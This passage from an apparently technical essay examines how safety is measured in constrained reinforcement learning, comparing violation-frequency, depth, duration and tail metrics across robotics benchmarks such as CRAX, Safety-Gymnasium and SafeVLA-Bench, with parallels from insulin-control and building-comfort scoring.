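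These measures can give conflicting results. In an invented example, two methods train for ten epochs with a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps. Method A has an average episode cost of 125 in the first two epochs and 20 in the other eight. Method B's average episode cost alternates between 45 and 20, ending on 20.

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Final episode cost | 20 | 20 |
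| Cost rate over training | 0.041 per step | 0.033 per step |
| Cumulative violation | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Violation frequency after the first 30% | 0% | 43% |
| Average time to safety | 2 epochs | 1 epoch |

A and B would look the same in a table of final results, but B violated the constraint less overall and recovered faster each time. A's violations all came early, in the part of training that the violation frequency leaves out. B is probably the better choice for training on a real robot, while someone training in simulation might trust A's final policy more, because its cost had stopped fluctuating.

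CRAX's results contain a real pair of this kind, PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID, whose order on safety depends on whether one looks at the end of training or the whole of it. PPO-PID is a variant of PPO-Lagrangian that adjusts the weight on cost using the cost's current size and trend as well as its accumulated excess, which damps the swings. On the task with a running humanoid, PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID finish with nearly the same return (2,443 and 2,416), and PPO-Lagrangian has a slightly lower final cost (12.0 against 14.3). But PPO-PID had the lower cumulative violation on every task where either method went over budget, including this one.

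A long time to safety is not always a fault, because a method may make smaller corrections to avoid overshooting. CSPO does this where a slight change in the network sharply alters the cost. On a humanoid task, Belouadah and colleagues found that it took 6.2 epochs on average to recover in such regions and kept about 99% of its return, compared with 2.3 epochs and all of its return where the cost was less sensitive.

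### A ladder of baselines

Most of these comparisons include unconstrained PPO, which is not penalized for entering hazards. A lower cost than PPO's therefore shows only that a method responds to cost at all, which almost any safety method should do. Whether the method is worth using depends on harder comparisons, which the next table gives for the warehouse robot.

| Baseline | Warehouse version | What doing better would establish |
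|---|---|---|
| A controller that does nothing | the robot stays on its charger | the new controller does useful work |
| Unconstrained learning | U | training took the cost into account |
| Rules or model predictive control | the robot stops when a person comes within two metres | learning adds something to conventional engineering |
| A tuned Lagrangian method | T | the new idea adds something to the standard one |
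| The best published method | whatever currently leads on the task | the new method advances the field |

The controller that does nothing needs a different comparison from the others. The new controller has to fetch more bins than the parked robot and then justify the violations it adds, which for N occur in 20 episodes per 1,000. This baseline takes no effort to run, and it would show that several controllers in published tables avoid violations but accomplish little. On four of Safety-Gymnasium's 20 navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian has a cost of 0.00, but its return is at most 13% of PPO's and is negative on one of them.

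In a more extreme case from CRAX, the hardest version of one task requires a six-legged robot to walk using only its middle legs. Five constrained methods have average costs between 1.1 and 1.6, against 135.9 for PPO, a reduction of about 99% for each. All five count as safe, but their returns are 0.0 or 0.1, against 15.6 for PPO. P3O's return of 0.1 on this task gave it one of its eight wins.

Conventional controllers are the most neglected baseline. Model predictive control, for example, uses a model of the machine to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first step of the best plan that respects the limits, and then plans again. The safe-control-gym suite was built to compare such controllers with learned ones. The comparisons in Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX include only reinforcement learning methods, and Tomilin and colleagues leave model-based methods to future work. A warehouse operator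 therefore cannot tell from either suite whether any of the learned controllers would beat a rule that stops the robot near people.

Simple learned baselines can also be surprisingly strong. Tomilin and colleagues include PPOCost, which subtracts the cost from the reward and otherwise ignores the budget. It is safe only half the time over the whole suite, but on the hardest version of a task in which a two-legged robot must avoid stepping on hazards, it earned a return of 4,303 within the budget. The best of the more elaborate methods that stayed within the budget earned 2,098.

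### How tuning changes the ranking

A Lagrangian baseline is demanding only if someone has tuned it, since a poorly tuned one can perform so badly that almost any method beats it. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) used a baseline that combined soft actor-critic, a method that learns from stored experience, with a Lagrangian weight on cost. On a navigation task, raising the policy's learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003 made the return collapse to about zero. The network that estimates future cost could also drift to about −800, on a scale that should run from 0 to 100, unless it was prevented from going below zero.

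Whether a method appears safe can also depend on its implementation. Ji and colleagues compared their own code with two older libraries. On the humanoid speed-limit task, TRPO-Lagrangian used 2.38 times the budget in their version and reached 72% of PPO's return. It used 0.01 times the budget in the second and reached 5% of PPO's return, and it used 0.79 times the budget in the third and reached 71%. A researcher could truthfully call any of the three TRPO-Lagrangian, but the first would be easy to beat on safety, the second easy to beat on return, and the third harder to beat on either.

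On a task in which a one-legged robot hops under a speed limit, with a cost budget of 25, Belouadah and colleagues report a return of 1,692 for CSPO and 607 for PPO-Lagrangian. Spoor and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian from the same library on the same task and budget, and report a return of 1,683, with little variation across ten seeds. The comparison is rough, because the two groups summarise their runs differently and may have trained for different lengths of time, but most of CSPO's apparent advantage in return seems to come from a weak run of the baseline. CSPO still had a much lower cost, 7.1 against 24.5 for PPO-Lagrangian.

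CRAX provides the best evidence on tuning because its developers changed one setting at a time. In their main results for a block-pushing task, FOCOPS earns a return of 64.3 and PPO-Lagrangian only 26.6, both within the budget. PPO-Lagrangian's clip setting limits how far one update can change the policy and has nothing to do with safety. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the return to 81.2 at a cost of 24.9, in a shorter run with three seeds. FOCOPS does not use the clip, and the best result from tuning its own settings was 71.2, so tuning the clip reversed the ranking.

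Tomilin and colleagues found that the cost was much less sensitive than the return. PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the budget in all but one configuration on two of the three tasks they swept. However, *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) had reported that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to how fast the weight on cost changes, and that swings in the weight disturb both reward and cost. The two findings may be compatible, because CRAX trains for hundreds of millions of steps, which gives the swings time to settle. Even with that much training, the setting that changed the weight fastest left the average cost at 28.3 on a task with a robot arm.

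Poor tuning tends to show up as low return in long runs and as excess cost in short ones. Either way, a new method looks better when compared with a poorly tuned baseline. Researchers can guard against this by giving every method the same number of tuning runs and reporting that number. A large improvement over PPO-Lagrangian is less convincing when the paper describes tuning only the new method.

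### How the budget changes the ranking

Even well-tuned methods can rank differently when the cost budget changes. Spoor and colleagues tested this on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks in 2,480 training runs. They first fixed the weight on cost at 25 values from 0.1 to 10 and plotted the return and cost that each produced. The upper edge of these points is a Pareto frontier, which shows the highest return they could reach at each cost. Tightening the budget slightly reduces return a lot where the frontier is steep and hardly at all where it is flat.

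The slope of the frontier varies within a single task. For the hopping robot, the frontier is steep below a cost of about 25, fairly flat from there to about 300, and steep again above that. A budget of 25 is at the first bend, so small differences in how closely methods track the budget could produce large differences in return.

Spoor and colleagues then compared two automatic ways of adjusting the weight, the PID update already described and the ordinary PPO-Lagrangian update, which adds a multiple of the excess cost each time. The next table gives their results on two tasks, with the return first and the average cost in brackets.

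| Task and budget | Ordinary update | PID update | Higher return within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing buttons, d = 10 | 0.47 (7.8) | 3.83 (15.6) | ordinary |
| Pressing buttons, d = 25 | 5.59 (26.7) | 5.41 (24.9) | PID |
| Four-legged running, d = 25 | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) | PID |
| Four-legged running, d = 400 | 2,727 (323) | 2,204 (377) | ordinary |

On the buttons task a looser budget favours PID, and on the running task it favours the ordinary update. The differences in return are often small compared with the spread between seeds, and in both rows with a budget of 25 the ordinary update loses only because its cost exceeds the budget, by less than three units. On the goal navigation task with a budget of 25, neither update nor the best fixed weight kept to the budget, so there was no winner. A paper that tests only one budget could report any of these outcomes as a general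 result.

Spoor and colleagues recommend at least two budgets for each task, one from a steep part of the frontier and one from a flatter part. They suggest 15 and 40 for navigation to a goal, and 5, 200 and 400 for the hopping robot. The customary 25 is not on their list for any of the eight tasks. These budgets are sensible for comparing training methods, but they are not based on how much violation anyone should accept. If each violating step counts as 1 against the budget, a budget of 400 allows a controller to break the speed limit for 40% of a 1,000-step episode.

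For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced return by much more than raising it to 35 increased it. An evaluation at 25 alone would therefore overstate how well the method performs under stricter limits.

### Reading cost beside task progress

A controller that moves less usually has fewer chances to hit anything. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) shows how far this can distort a comparison. Tetteh and Fleming trained PPO-Lagrangian with added signals from a model that matches images to text, such as a description of a car about to hit a barrier. One of their tests was FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium task where a race car must follow a walled track through seven stages, past 200 barriers.

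Tetteh and Fleming evaluated 20 trained policies for 50 episodes each, and the car did not complete a single stage in any of the 1,000 episodes. The policies' costs still differed considerably. Across the averages of six groups of policies, cost correlated at 0.98 with distance driven and 0.99 with net progress along the track. Much of this correlation comes from two groups that drove much further than the others. Among the other four, distance barely varied but cost differed by a factor of 2.5, so distance does not fully explain the differences in cost. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that a lower cost on this task mostly reflects less movement and does not establish safer control.

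The same results looked good or bad depending on the baseline. An episode counted as a catastrophe if its cost was more than four times the budget.

| Controller | Catastrophes | Episodes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 8 | 100 | 8.0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, matched settings | 1 | 40 | 2.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, other settings | 11 | 60 | 18.3% |

The new method has 56% fewer catastrophes than the baseline in the last row, but more than three times as many as the matched baseline. Both baselines are PPO-Lagrangian, but the matched one differs in its number of updates, initial weight on cost and training seeds. The matched comparison is fairer in principle, though it is based on only two training runs and one catastrophe. Tetteh and Fleming rightly treat the whole comparison as uninformative about safety, and printing both baselines lets readers see why.

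The return can also mislead if it includes bonuses that the developers added to help training. On FormulaOne, the new method's training log showed an average return of 31.8, but in evaluation, with the bonus removed, the return was 0.06. A reader who checked the logged return alongside the cost would have thought the car was making progress. Distance covered, stages completed or bins delivered are harder to misread.

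This problem also affects tasks that the controllers can partly solve. On the hardest of three settings in the MetaDrive driving simulator, the new method lowered the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4%, a relative reduction of 39%. This was the clearest success in the study, with ten seeds per method and an improvement on nine of them. But 28.6% of the new method's episodes had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. Some of the reduction in catastrophes may come from cars that hardly drove. Reporting a rate per kilometre, or comparing only episodes with similar progress, would help distinguish caution from inactivity.

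Dividing cost by distance has its own weakness, since a car that hits a barrier after one metre would have a very high rate. Reporting the share of episodes that complete the task without a violation avoids both problems. On FormulaOne that share would have been zero for every method, so the result would not have looked like progress in safety.

### Reasons to keep an unconstrained reference

Unconstrained PPO is a weak baseline for judging a safety method, but it is still worth reporting because it helps check the task. If PPO stays within the cost budget, the budget is too loose to test a safety method. This happened on two of CRAX's eight tasks at the easiest level. On one of them, in which a humanoid moves under a low ceiling, PPO had the highest return of any method that counted as safe, even though it ignores cost.

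An unconstrained run also shows whether a task is learnable. When Tomilin and colleagues trained controllers on camera images instead of exact positions, no method, including unconstrained PPO, learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks. The cause was the difficulty of learning from images rather than the safety constraint. PPO's failure on FormulaOne likewise shows that the task is hard to learn even without a constraint.

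The return of an unconstrained controller gives a rough idea of how much reward other methods give up for safety. The 45% loss of reward on the speed-limit tasks helps someone decide whether a limit is worth imposing, and readers need it alongside the 98% reduction in cost. PPO needs tuning for this purpose as much as any other baseline. On one of Safety-Gymnasium's box-pushing tasks, a constrained method earned 5.3 times PPO's return while staying within the cost budget. An unconstrained controller could have used the same policy, so PPO's return must have been far below the best available. Dividing other methods' returns by PPO's on that task therefore greatly understates how much reward they give up for safety.

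## How deep and how long violations are

In most of the benchmark results above, the cost rises by 1 for every violating step. A robot therefore incurs the same cost per step whether it is a centimetre or a metre inside a forbidden zone, and ten brief entries add the same cost as one stay with the same total number of steps.

### Frequency, depth and duration

Suppose the warehouse developers add a sensor that records how far the robot is past the line. Let x_t be the measured position at step t and L the limit. The depth of a violation at step t is then v_t = max(0, x_t − L). Each step lasts Δt seconds. From the log, the developers can calculate five figures that a count of violations combines or leaves out.

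| Quantity | Formula | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| How often | episodes with v_t > 0 at any step / all episodes | share of episodes |
| How far | largest v_t in the episode | metres |
| How long at a stretch | Δt × longest unbroken run of steps with v_t > 0 | seconds |
| How long in total | Δt × number of steps with v_t > 0 | seconds |
| Depth-time integral | Δt × sum of v_t | metre-seconds |

In a second, simpler test, T again breaks the limit in 25 of 1,000 episodes and N in 20, but each violating episode now contains a single entry at a constant depth. T's entries last 0.2 seconds at 0.02 metres, and N's last 2 seconds at 0.10 metres.

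| | T | N | N relative to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating episodes | 25 | 20 | 0.8 times |
| Depth | 0.02 m | 0.10 m | 5 times |
| Longest violation | 0.2 s | 2 s | 10 times |
| Total violating time | 5 s | 40 s | 8 times |
| Depth-time integral | 0.1 m·s | 4 m·s | 40 times |

The developers could still truthfully report 20% fewer violating episodes. But T's entries look like small positioning errors, while N's entries last long enough for someone to walk into the robot.

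The integral combines depth and duration, so it is the same for 40 seconds at 10 centimetres as for one second at 4 metres, even though a 4-metre violation would put the robot among the workers. Readers therefore need the greatest depth as well. They may also need both the total duration and the longest continuous stretch, since these can rank two controllers differently, as they did for the two constrained versions of the handheld surgical robot.

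Which figure matters most depends on how the harm happens. A hard knock can break a glass in a few milliseconds, so the peak force matters more than its duration. Low blood sugar or a cold room does more harm the longer it lasts.

### Consecutive cost steps

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure of the longest stretches, which they call expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They designed it to measure safety during training. The calculation has five steps:

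1. Choose a part of training. Eckel and colleagues use the first, middle and last thirds.
2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. Take the largest of these values in each batch of episodes that the method collects between updates.
4. Keep only the highest batch values, here the top tenth.
5. Average them.

N's episode with two stays in the zone, of 15 and 9 steps, scores 0.015 because its longest stay lasts 15 of the 1,000 steps. The 9-step stay does not affect the score.

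The next table gives results for a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simple robot drives in a circle, with a cost budget of 25. SAC-Lagrangian, described in the previous section, combines soft actor-critic with a weight on cost. WCSAC is a variant that is meant to limit the average cost of the worst half of episodes.

| Method | Episodes per batch | EMCC by third of training | Cost rate over training | Final episode cost |
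|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 20 | 0.57, 0.35, 0.29 | 0.05 | 13 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 20 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 | 0.17 | 75 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 | 0.33 | 182 |
| WCSAC | 1 | 0.84, 0.56, 0.64 | 0.18 | 93 |

SAC-Lagrangian broke the limit at a third of all training steps, nearly twice as often as WCSAC. But in the last third of training, its longest violations lasted about 21% of an episode, compared with 64% for WCSAC. SAC-Lagrangian therefore had many shorter violations, perhaps because the robot crossed the boundary and came back on each lap. Neither method finished close to the budget.

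Eckel and colleagues also compare SAC-Lagrangian with TRPO-Lagrangian and conclude that TRPO-Lagrangian explored more dangerously despite its lower cost rate. This conclusion is less convincing, because the third step takes a maximum over 20 episodes for one method and over a single episode for the other. Suppose two methods behave identically, and each has a violation lasting half the episode in 2% of episodes and no violations in the rest. With 20 episodes per batch, about a third of the batches contain an episode with a violation, so the top tenth of batches all score 0.5 and the EMCC is 0.5. With one episode per batch, only a fifth of the top tenth contain a violation, so the EMCC is 0.1.

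Batch size may also explain part of their result for the hopping robot with a speed limit. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian's episode cost was lower than that of SAC-LB, another method based on soft actor-critic, because its robot kept falling over and ending the episode. Dividing by episode length is a good way to correct for this, and TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76. But TRPO-Lagrangian's batches contained ten episodes, while SAC-LB's contained one.

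Finally, EMCC ignores depth, so a controller that cuts quickly through the middle of a forbidden region can score well. On the hardest level of Circle2D, a small test task built by Eckel and colleagues, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the region. Its final episode cost was 9, over the budget of 5, yet it had the lowest EMCC of the five methods in the last third of training, at 0.19. That is close to 0.18, which is nine steps divided by the maximum of 50, so the score mostly reflects how short the crossing was. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise reading EMCC alongside the cost curve.

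### Excess over the budget

"Violation magnitude" sounds like a measure of physical depth, but in safe reinforcement learning it can mean how far an episode's cost exceeds the budget. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, define it as

violation magnitude = (1 / m) × sum of (C_i − d),

where the sum covers the m episodes whose cost C_i is above the budget d. If each violating step costs 1, a magnitude of 10 means ten steps more than the budget allowed. It contains no information about how far past the line the robot went. With the usual budget of 25, N's 20-step entries would not even count as violations.

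Zhang and colleagues use the measure to test a new way of adjusting the weight on cost. Their method, ADRC, uses a technique from control engineering that estimates disturbances and cancels them. The next table shows their results over all of training for a car driving in a circle. The last column is the reported magnitude divided by the share of episodes over budget.

| Method | Episodes over budget | Reported magnitude | Magnitude / share over budget |
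|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.7% | 15.9 | 34 |
| PPO-PID | 52.8% | 12.3 | 23 |
| PPO with ADRC | 21.4% | 7.7 | 36 |

PPO-PID went over budget more often than PPO-Lagrangian but by less, which a violation rate alone would not show. The last column is needed because the reported magnitudes do not seem to follow the printed formula. On a task where a racecar pushes a box, PPO-PID went over budget in 71% of episodes, by a reported average of 28.2. If that average covered only the violating episodes, the mean cost could be at most about 25 + 0.71 × 28.2 = 45, but the table gives 49.7. Differences between seeds could explain only part of this gap. The figures fit an average over all episodes, counting those within budget as zero.

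If so, the reported magnitude falls whenever violations become rarer, even if each one is as bad as before. In the circle task, ADRC's over-budget episodes would then have exceeded the budget by about 36 on average, more than PPO-PID's 23. This estimate is rough because results varied greatly between the five seeds. On another task, in which a racecar drives to a goal, ADRC does best on both measures. But a reader of the original table would conclude that ADRC's violations in the circle task were both rarer and milder, when they may only have been rarer.

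The abstract reports reductions of up to 74% in violations and 89% in their magnitude. In the main comparison of PPO methods, ADRC still went over budget in 21% to 50% of training episodes, depending on the task.

### SafeVLA-Bench: scoring the depth of violations in recorded runs

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures the physical depth of violations directly. It evaluates vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually rank these models by how often they complete a task, so a robot can get full marks for putting a bottle on a shelf even if it slams the bottle into the shelf.

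Fan and colleagues kept the tasks of two existing simulated suites, LIBERO (a robot arm at a table) and RoboCasa-365 (a mobile robot in a kitchen), and recorded forces, positions and joint torques during each run. They then scored the recordings against rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. One rule is that the contact force must always stay below 200 newtons. The logic gives each run a robustness value ρ, the smallest margin by which the run kept to the rule:

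ρ = smallest value of (200 − force at step t) over the run.

A run with a peak force of 150 newtons has a robustness of 50, one with a peak of 201 newtons has a robustness of −1, and one with a peak of 500 newtons has a robustness of −300. SafeManip's yes-or-no monitors, described in the first section, would give the last two runs the same result.

The suite has eight kinds of rule. Three limit contact forces to 200 newtons, a figure taken from a specification for robots that work beside people. Four more set limits of 5 millimetres on moving a bystander object (one that isn't part of the task), 15 degrees on tilting a carried object, 2 centimetres on the slip of a gripped object, and 87 newton-metres on joint torque. The last forbids the robot from hitting its own arm. Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so the tilt limit is off when the task is to put a bottle into a wine rack.

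To compare newtons with millimetres, Fan and colleagues set a "severe" level s for each rule, usually twice the limit τ. The depth of a violation in one run is

depth = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / |s − τ|).

For contact force, s is 400 newtons. A peak of 201 newtons has a depth of 0.005, a peak of 300 has a depth of 0.5, and any peak of 400 or more has a depth of 1. A run's score is the depth of its deepest violation of any rule. The Violation Severity Index (VSI) is the average score over all runs, with safe runs counted as zero. A run in which the robot hits its own arm always gets the maximum score.

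One evaluation covered 24 models in 22,500 runs. On LIBERO, fifteen models completed more than 90% of their tasks, but each broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. The safest of the fifteen, at 18%, completed 97.6% of its tasks. On RoboCasa-365, between 38% and 56% of each model's successful runs were unsafe.

The next table gives results for the four kitchen models that Fan and colleagues tested on identical starting conditions, with 900 runs each. The last column divides the VSI by the share of unsafe runs to give the average depth among unsafe runs.

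| Model | Tasks completed | Successful but unsafe runs | All unsafe runs | VSI | Average depth when unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 32.4% | 12.3% | 55.9% | 0.318 | 0.57 |
| π₀.₅ | 42.3% | 19.8% | 48.8% | 0.195 | 0.40 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 47.2% | 26.3% | 59.3% | 0.268 | 0.45 |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 24.0% | 46.9% | 0.222 | 0.47 |

Fan and colleagues point out that π₀ has the fewest successful but unsafe runs and the highest VSI. This comparison overstates how much frequency and depth disagree, because the count of successful but unsafe runs leaves out failed runs, while VSI includes them. π₀ fails two-thirds of the time, and many of its failures are unsafe. But the models still rank differently on frequency and depth when both measures cover all runs. GR00T-N1.5 breaks rules most often, while π₀ has the deepest violations. RLDX-1 has slightly fewer unsafe runs than π₀.₅, a difference that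 could be chance, but its violations are deeper.

The recordings also show how long violations last. Each control step takes 0.05 seconds, and the last two columns give medians for the runs that broke the rule.

| Rule and suite | Runs that broke it | Share of the run in violation | Longest unbroken violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak contact force, LIBERO | 12.2% | 0.8% | 0.05 s |
| Peak contact force, RoboCasa-365 | 40.3% | 1.6% | 0.2 s |
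| Bystander object moved, LIBERO | 9.7% | 31.1% | 2.1 s |
| Bystander object moved, RoboCasa-365 | 4.7% | 19.6% | 2.4 s |
| Carried object tilted, LIBERO | 13.4% | 7.1% | 1.2 s |
| Carried object tilted, RoboCasa-365 | 46.9% | 17.0% | 2.9 s |

Excess force usually lasts for only a few steps, while displaced and tilted objects tend to stay that way for seconds. Adding up violating steps would therefore make a nudged salt shaker count as many times worse than a violent knock. The displacement rule measures distance from the starting position, and a salt shaker doesn't slide back by itself, so how long the violation lasts mostly depends on how early in the run the robot pushed it.

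Many force violations are so brief that it is unclear whether they should count. When Fan and colleagues required excess force to last at least two steps, 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% of those on RoboCasa-365 disappeared. Under this requirement, the fifteen most successful LIBERO models were still unsafe in 10% to 22% of runs. A brief impact can break things, so single-step peaks should count if they are real. But the simulator calculates contact only once per step, so it smooths short impacts, and the peaks it reports are partly artefacts.

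The rates depend heavily on the limits. The average share of safe runs on RoboCasa-365 is 49% with a force limit of 200 newtons, 26% at 100 newtons and 77% at 500. Fan and colleagues argue that the rankings of models are steadier. Over six moderate changes of limit, the average rank correlation with the original order was 0.84, where 1 means the same order, but one of those changes was to the torque limit, which no model came near. Raising the force limit to 500 newtons changed which model was safest in all five groups of tasks, although a new tie for first place counted as a change.

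The task itself may cause some violations. When the robot had to move an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every model broke a rule. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the task requires hard contact or the models have all learned unsafe behavior.

They also used the scores to retrain one model, π₀.₅, on pairs of successful runs, one safe and one unsafe. Averaged over three seeds, unsafe runs on one group of LIBERO tasks fell from 15.0% to 9.2%, and the VSI fell from 0.107 to 0.060. Dividing the VSI by the share of unsafe runs gives an average depth of about 0.71 before retraining and 0.65 after. Retraining therefore cut unsafe runs by more than a third, but the remaining violations were nearly as deep on average as before.

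### Weighted scores for blood glucose and room temperature

Diabetes researchers have long needed to score violations by depth and duration. In automated insulin delivery, a controller reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose, which can lead to seizures within hours, while high glucose does most of its damage over years. The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and reports give the percentage of time in the range, below it and above it.

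These percentages measure total duration, and a second pair of limits, at 54 and 250 mg/dL, gives a coarse measure of depth. The percentages are also easy to interpret. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reports that people in a small randomised trial spent 1.9% of the time below 70 mg/dL with a neural-network controller and 1.8% with an established model predictive controller, or about 27 and 26 minutes a day.

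Time in range alone is a poor guide to low blood glucose, the more urgent danger. Klonoff, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia*, found a correlation of only 0.01 between time in range and time below range in the records of 225 adults. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that a safety filter raised time in range by 13% to 14% for controllers trained with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. That increase could come entirely from fewer highs, so the clinical risk index they also report is useful because it penalises lows more heavily.

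Klonoff and colleagues wanted one number that would match the judgment of specialists. They asked 330 clinicians to rank two-week glucose records, five at a time, from best to worst, and fitted a formula to the rankings. *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index in adults*, a report from a trial of glucose sensors, gives the formula in two parts. Multiplied out, it is

GRI = 3.0 × VLow + 2.4 × Low + 1.6 × VHigh + 0.8 × High,

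with a maximum of 100. VLow is the percentage of time below 54 mg/dL, Low is from 54 to 70, High is from 180 to 250, and VHigh is above 250. Higher scores are worse. The index had a correlation of 0.95 with the clinicians' rankings.

An older measure, the blood glucose risk index, avoids these steps at fixed limits. It maps each reading g onto a scale f(g) where lows and highs are roughly symmetrical, and assigns a risk of 10 × f(g)², so the risk rises smoothly as glucose moves away from the safe level. Developers use this index to judge and train learned insulin controllers, as in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026).

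Building engineers use the depth-time integral itself. BOPTEST, a set of simulated buildings for comparing heating and cooling controllers, including learned ones, reports thermal discomfort in kelvin-hours per zone. At each moment it takes the number of degrees by which a zone is outside its comfort range, adds these up over time and averages over zones:

discomfort = (1 / Z) × sum over zones of ∫ max(0, T_low − T, T − T_high) dt

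Here Z is the number of zones, T is the temperature of a zone, and T_low and T_high are its comfort limits. An office that is 1 kelvin too cold for ten hours scores 10 kelvin-hours, the same as one that is 10 kelvin too cold for one hour. Treating the two as equal is reasonable for mild discomfort, but the second office may be unusable for that hour. Averaging over zones can also hide a single bad room, since one freezing office in a 20-zone building adds only a twentieth of its discomfort to the score.

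### The dispute over weights

Critics of weighted scores say the weights are value judgements presented as measurements. The Diabetes Technology Society (2022), which announced the GRI, openly describes it as based on the opinions of the 330 clinicians. *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, a literature review, notes that the index is based on the clinicians' rankings, not on patients' later outcomes. The index also doesn't distinguish night from day, although low glucose is more dangerous during sleep.

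A weighted sum can also give a mild problem the same score as a grave one. Someone who spends 2% of a fortnight (nearly seven hours) below 54 mg/dL and the rest in range gets a GRI of 6. Someone who spends 7.5% of it (about 25 hours) slightly above 180 mg/dL and the rest in range also gets 6, though few doctors would see these as the same problem. *Association of the Glycemia Risk Index With Glycemic Metrics and Sensor Usage* studied 147 Saudi children who seldom had low glucose and found that higher scores correlated weakly with less time below range (−0.24). The index was mostly tracking high glucose, so a doctor looking only for high scores could miss some of the children with the most lows.

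The VSI has similar trade-offs. Pushing a bystander object by a centimetre and hitting a cupboard with 400 newtons of force both score 1, and because the score is capped, so does a 2,000-newton impact. Fan and colleagues say that their severe levels do not represent equal harm, but averaging the scores counts them as equal.

Defenders of weighted scores can reply that a plain count has weights too. Counting violating episodes gives each one a weight of 1 regardless of depth or duration, so a force of 201 newtons is as bad as one of 500. Counting violating steps makes a two-step impact twice as bad as a one-step impact. Time in range treats a minute at 50 mg/dL as no worse than a minute at 185 mg/dL. These weights are harder to defend than the GRI's, and readers are less likely to notice them.

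This reply seems right, and the warehouse example shows how to use it. Suppose each entry into the zone does some fixed harm, plus further harm in proportion to its depth-time integral. N has five fewer entries than T, but 3.9 metre-seconds more of intrusion. N is therefore the better controller only if the fixed harm of one entry is more than the harm of 3.9 / 5 = 0.78 metre-seconds of intrusion, or about eight seconds spent 10 centimetres inside the zone. A safety manager can judge whether that is plausible without choosing an exact weight. Anyone who prefers N because of its 20% reduction is already assuming it, probably without realising.

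Rare, grave events are still a problem for the reply, because enough small improvements can outweigh a disaster in any sum with finite weights. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* trained an insulin controller with a reward of up to 1 for each five-minute step and a penalty of 15 for letting glucose fall below 40 mg/dL, a level that can kill. The penalty equals the reward for 75 minutes of perfect control. The simulation also stops when this happens, so an early event loses most of the day's reward, but one near midnight loses little more than the 15 points. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* sets the penalty at 15,000 instead. With a weight that large, readers can presumably learn little from a score except whether the event happened, and a separate count would show that more clearly.

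Klonoff and colleagues combine low and high glucose into one index, the GRI, but recommend also showing the two parts separately. *Are all HCL systems the same?*, a registry study of children using three automated insulin systems, reports emergencies alongside the index. The median GRI was 27 for one system and 31 and 32 for the other two, a statistically significant advantage for the first. The study found no significant difference in severe low-glucose events or in ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin. These events are rare enough that the study could have missed a real difference, but a reader who saw only the index might have assumed that the system with the best score also had the fewest emergencies.

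## The worst episodes behind a safe average

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming describe a controller that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average episode cost is 10, well within the usual budget of 25, even though one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. Averaging the depth or duration of violations over episodes has the same weakness, because many clean runs can offset a few terrible ones. To learn about the terrible ones, readers need a measure of the tail, the high-cost end of the distribution.

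### Quantiles, CVaR and the maximum

The 90% quantile of the episode cost is the lowest value that at least 90% of episodes stay at or below. In the example it is 0, and it would still be 0 if each of the ten bad episodes had a cost of 1,000. A quantile, known in finance as the value at risk, marks where the worst episodes begin but does not measure how bad they are.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages the costs beyond that point:

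CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, from u = 1 − α to u = 1

Here C is the episode cost, q(u) is its u-quantile and α is the fraction of worst episodes. With 100 test episodes sorted from cheapest to costliest, the estimate for α = 0.1 is simply the average of the last ten:

estimate = (C₉₁ + C₉₂ + … + C₁₀₀) / 10

In the example this is 100. The maximum, the highest cost in any test episode, is also 100.

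Tetteh and Fleming call a controller tail-safe if its CVaR for the worst 10% of episodes is within the budget. This is stricter than limiting the average over all episodes, and it implies that no more than 10% of episodes exceed the budget.

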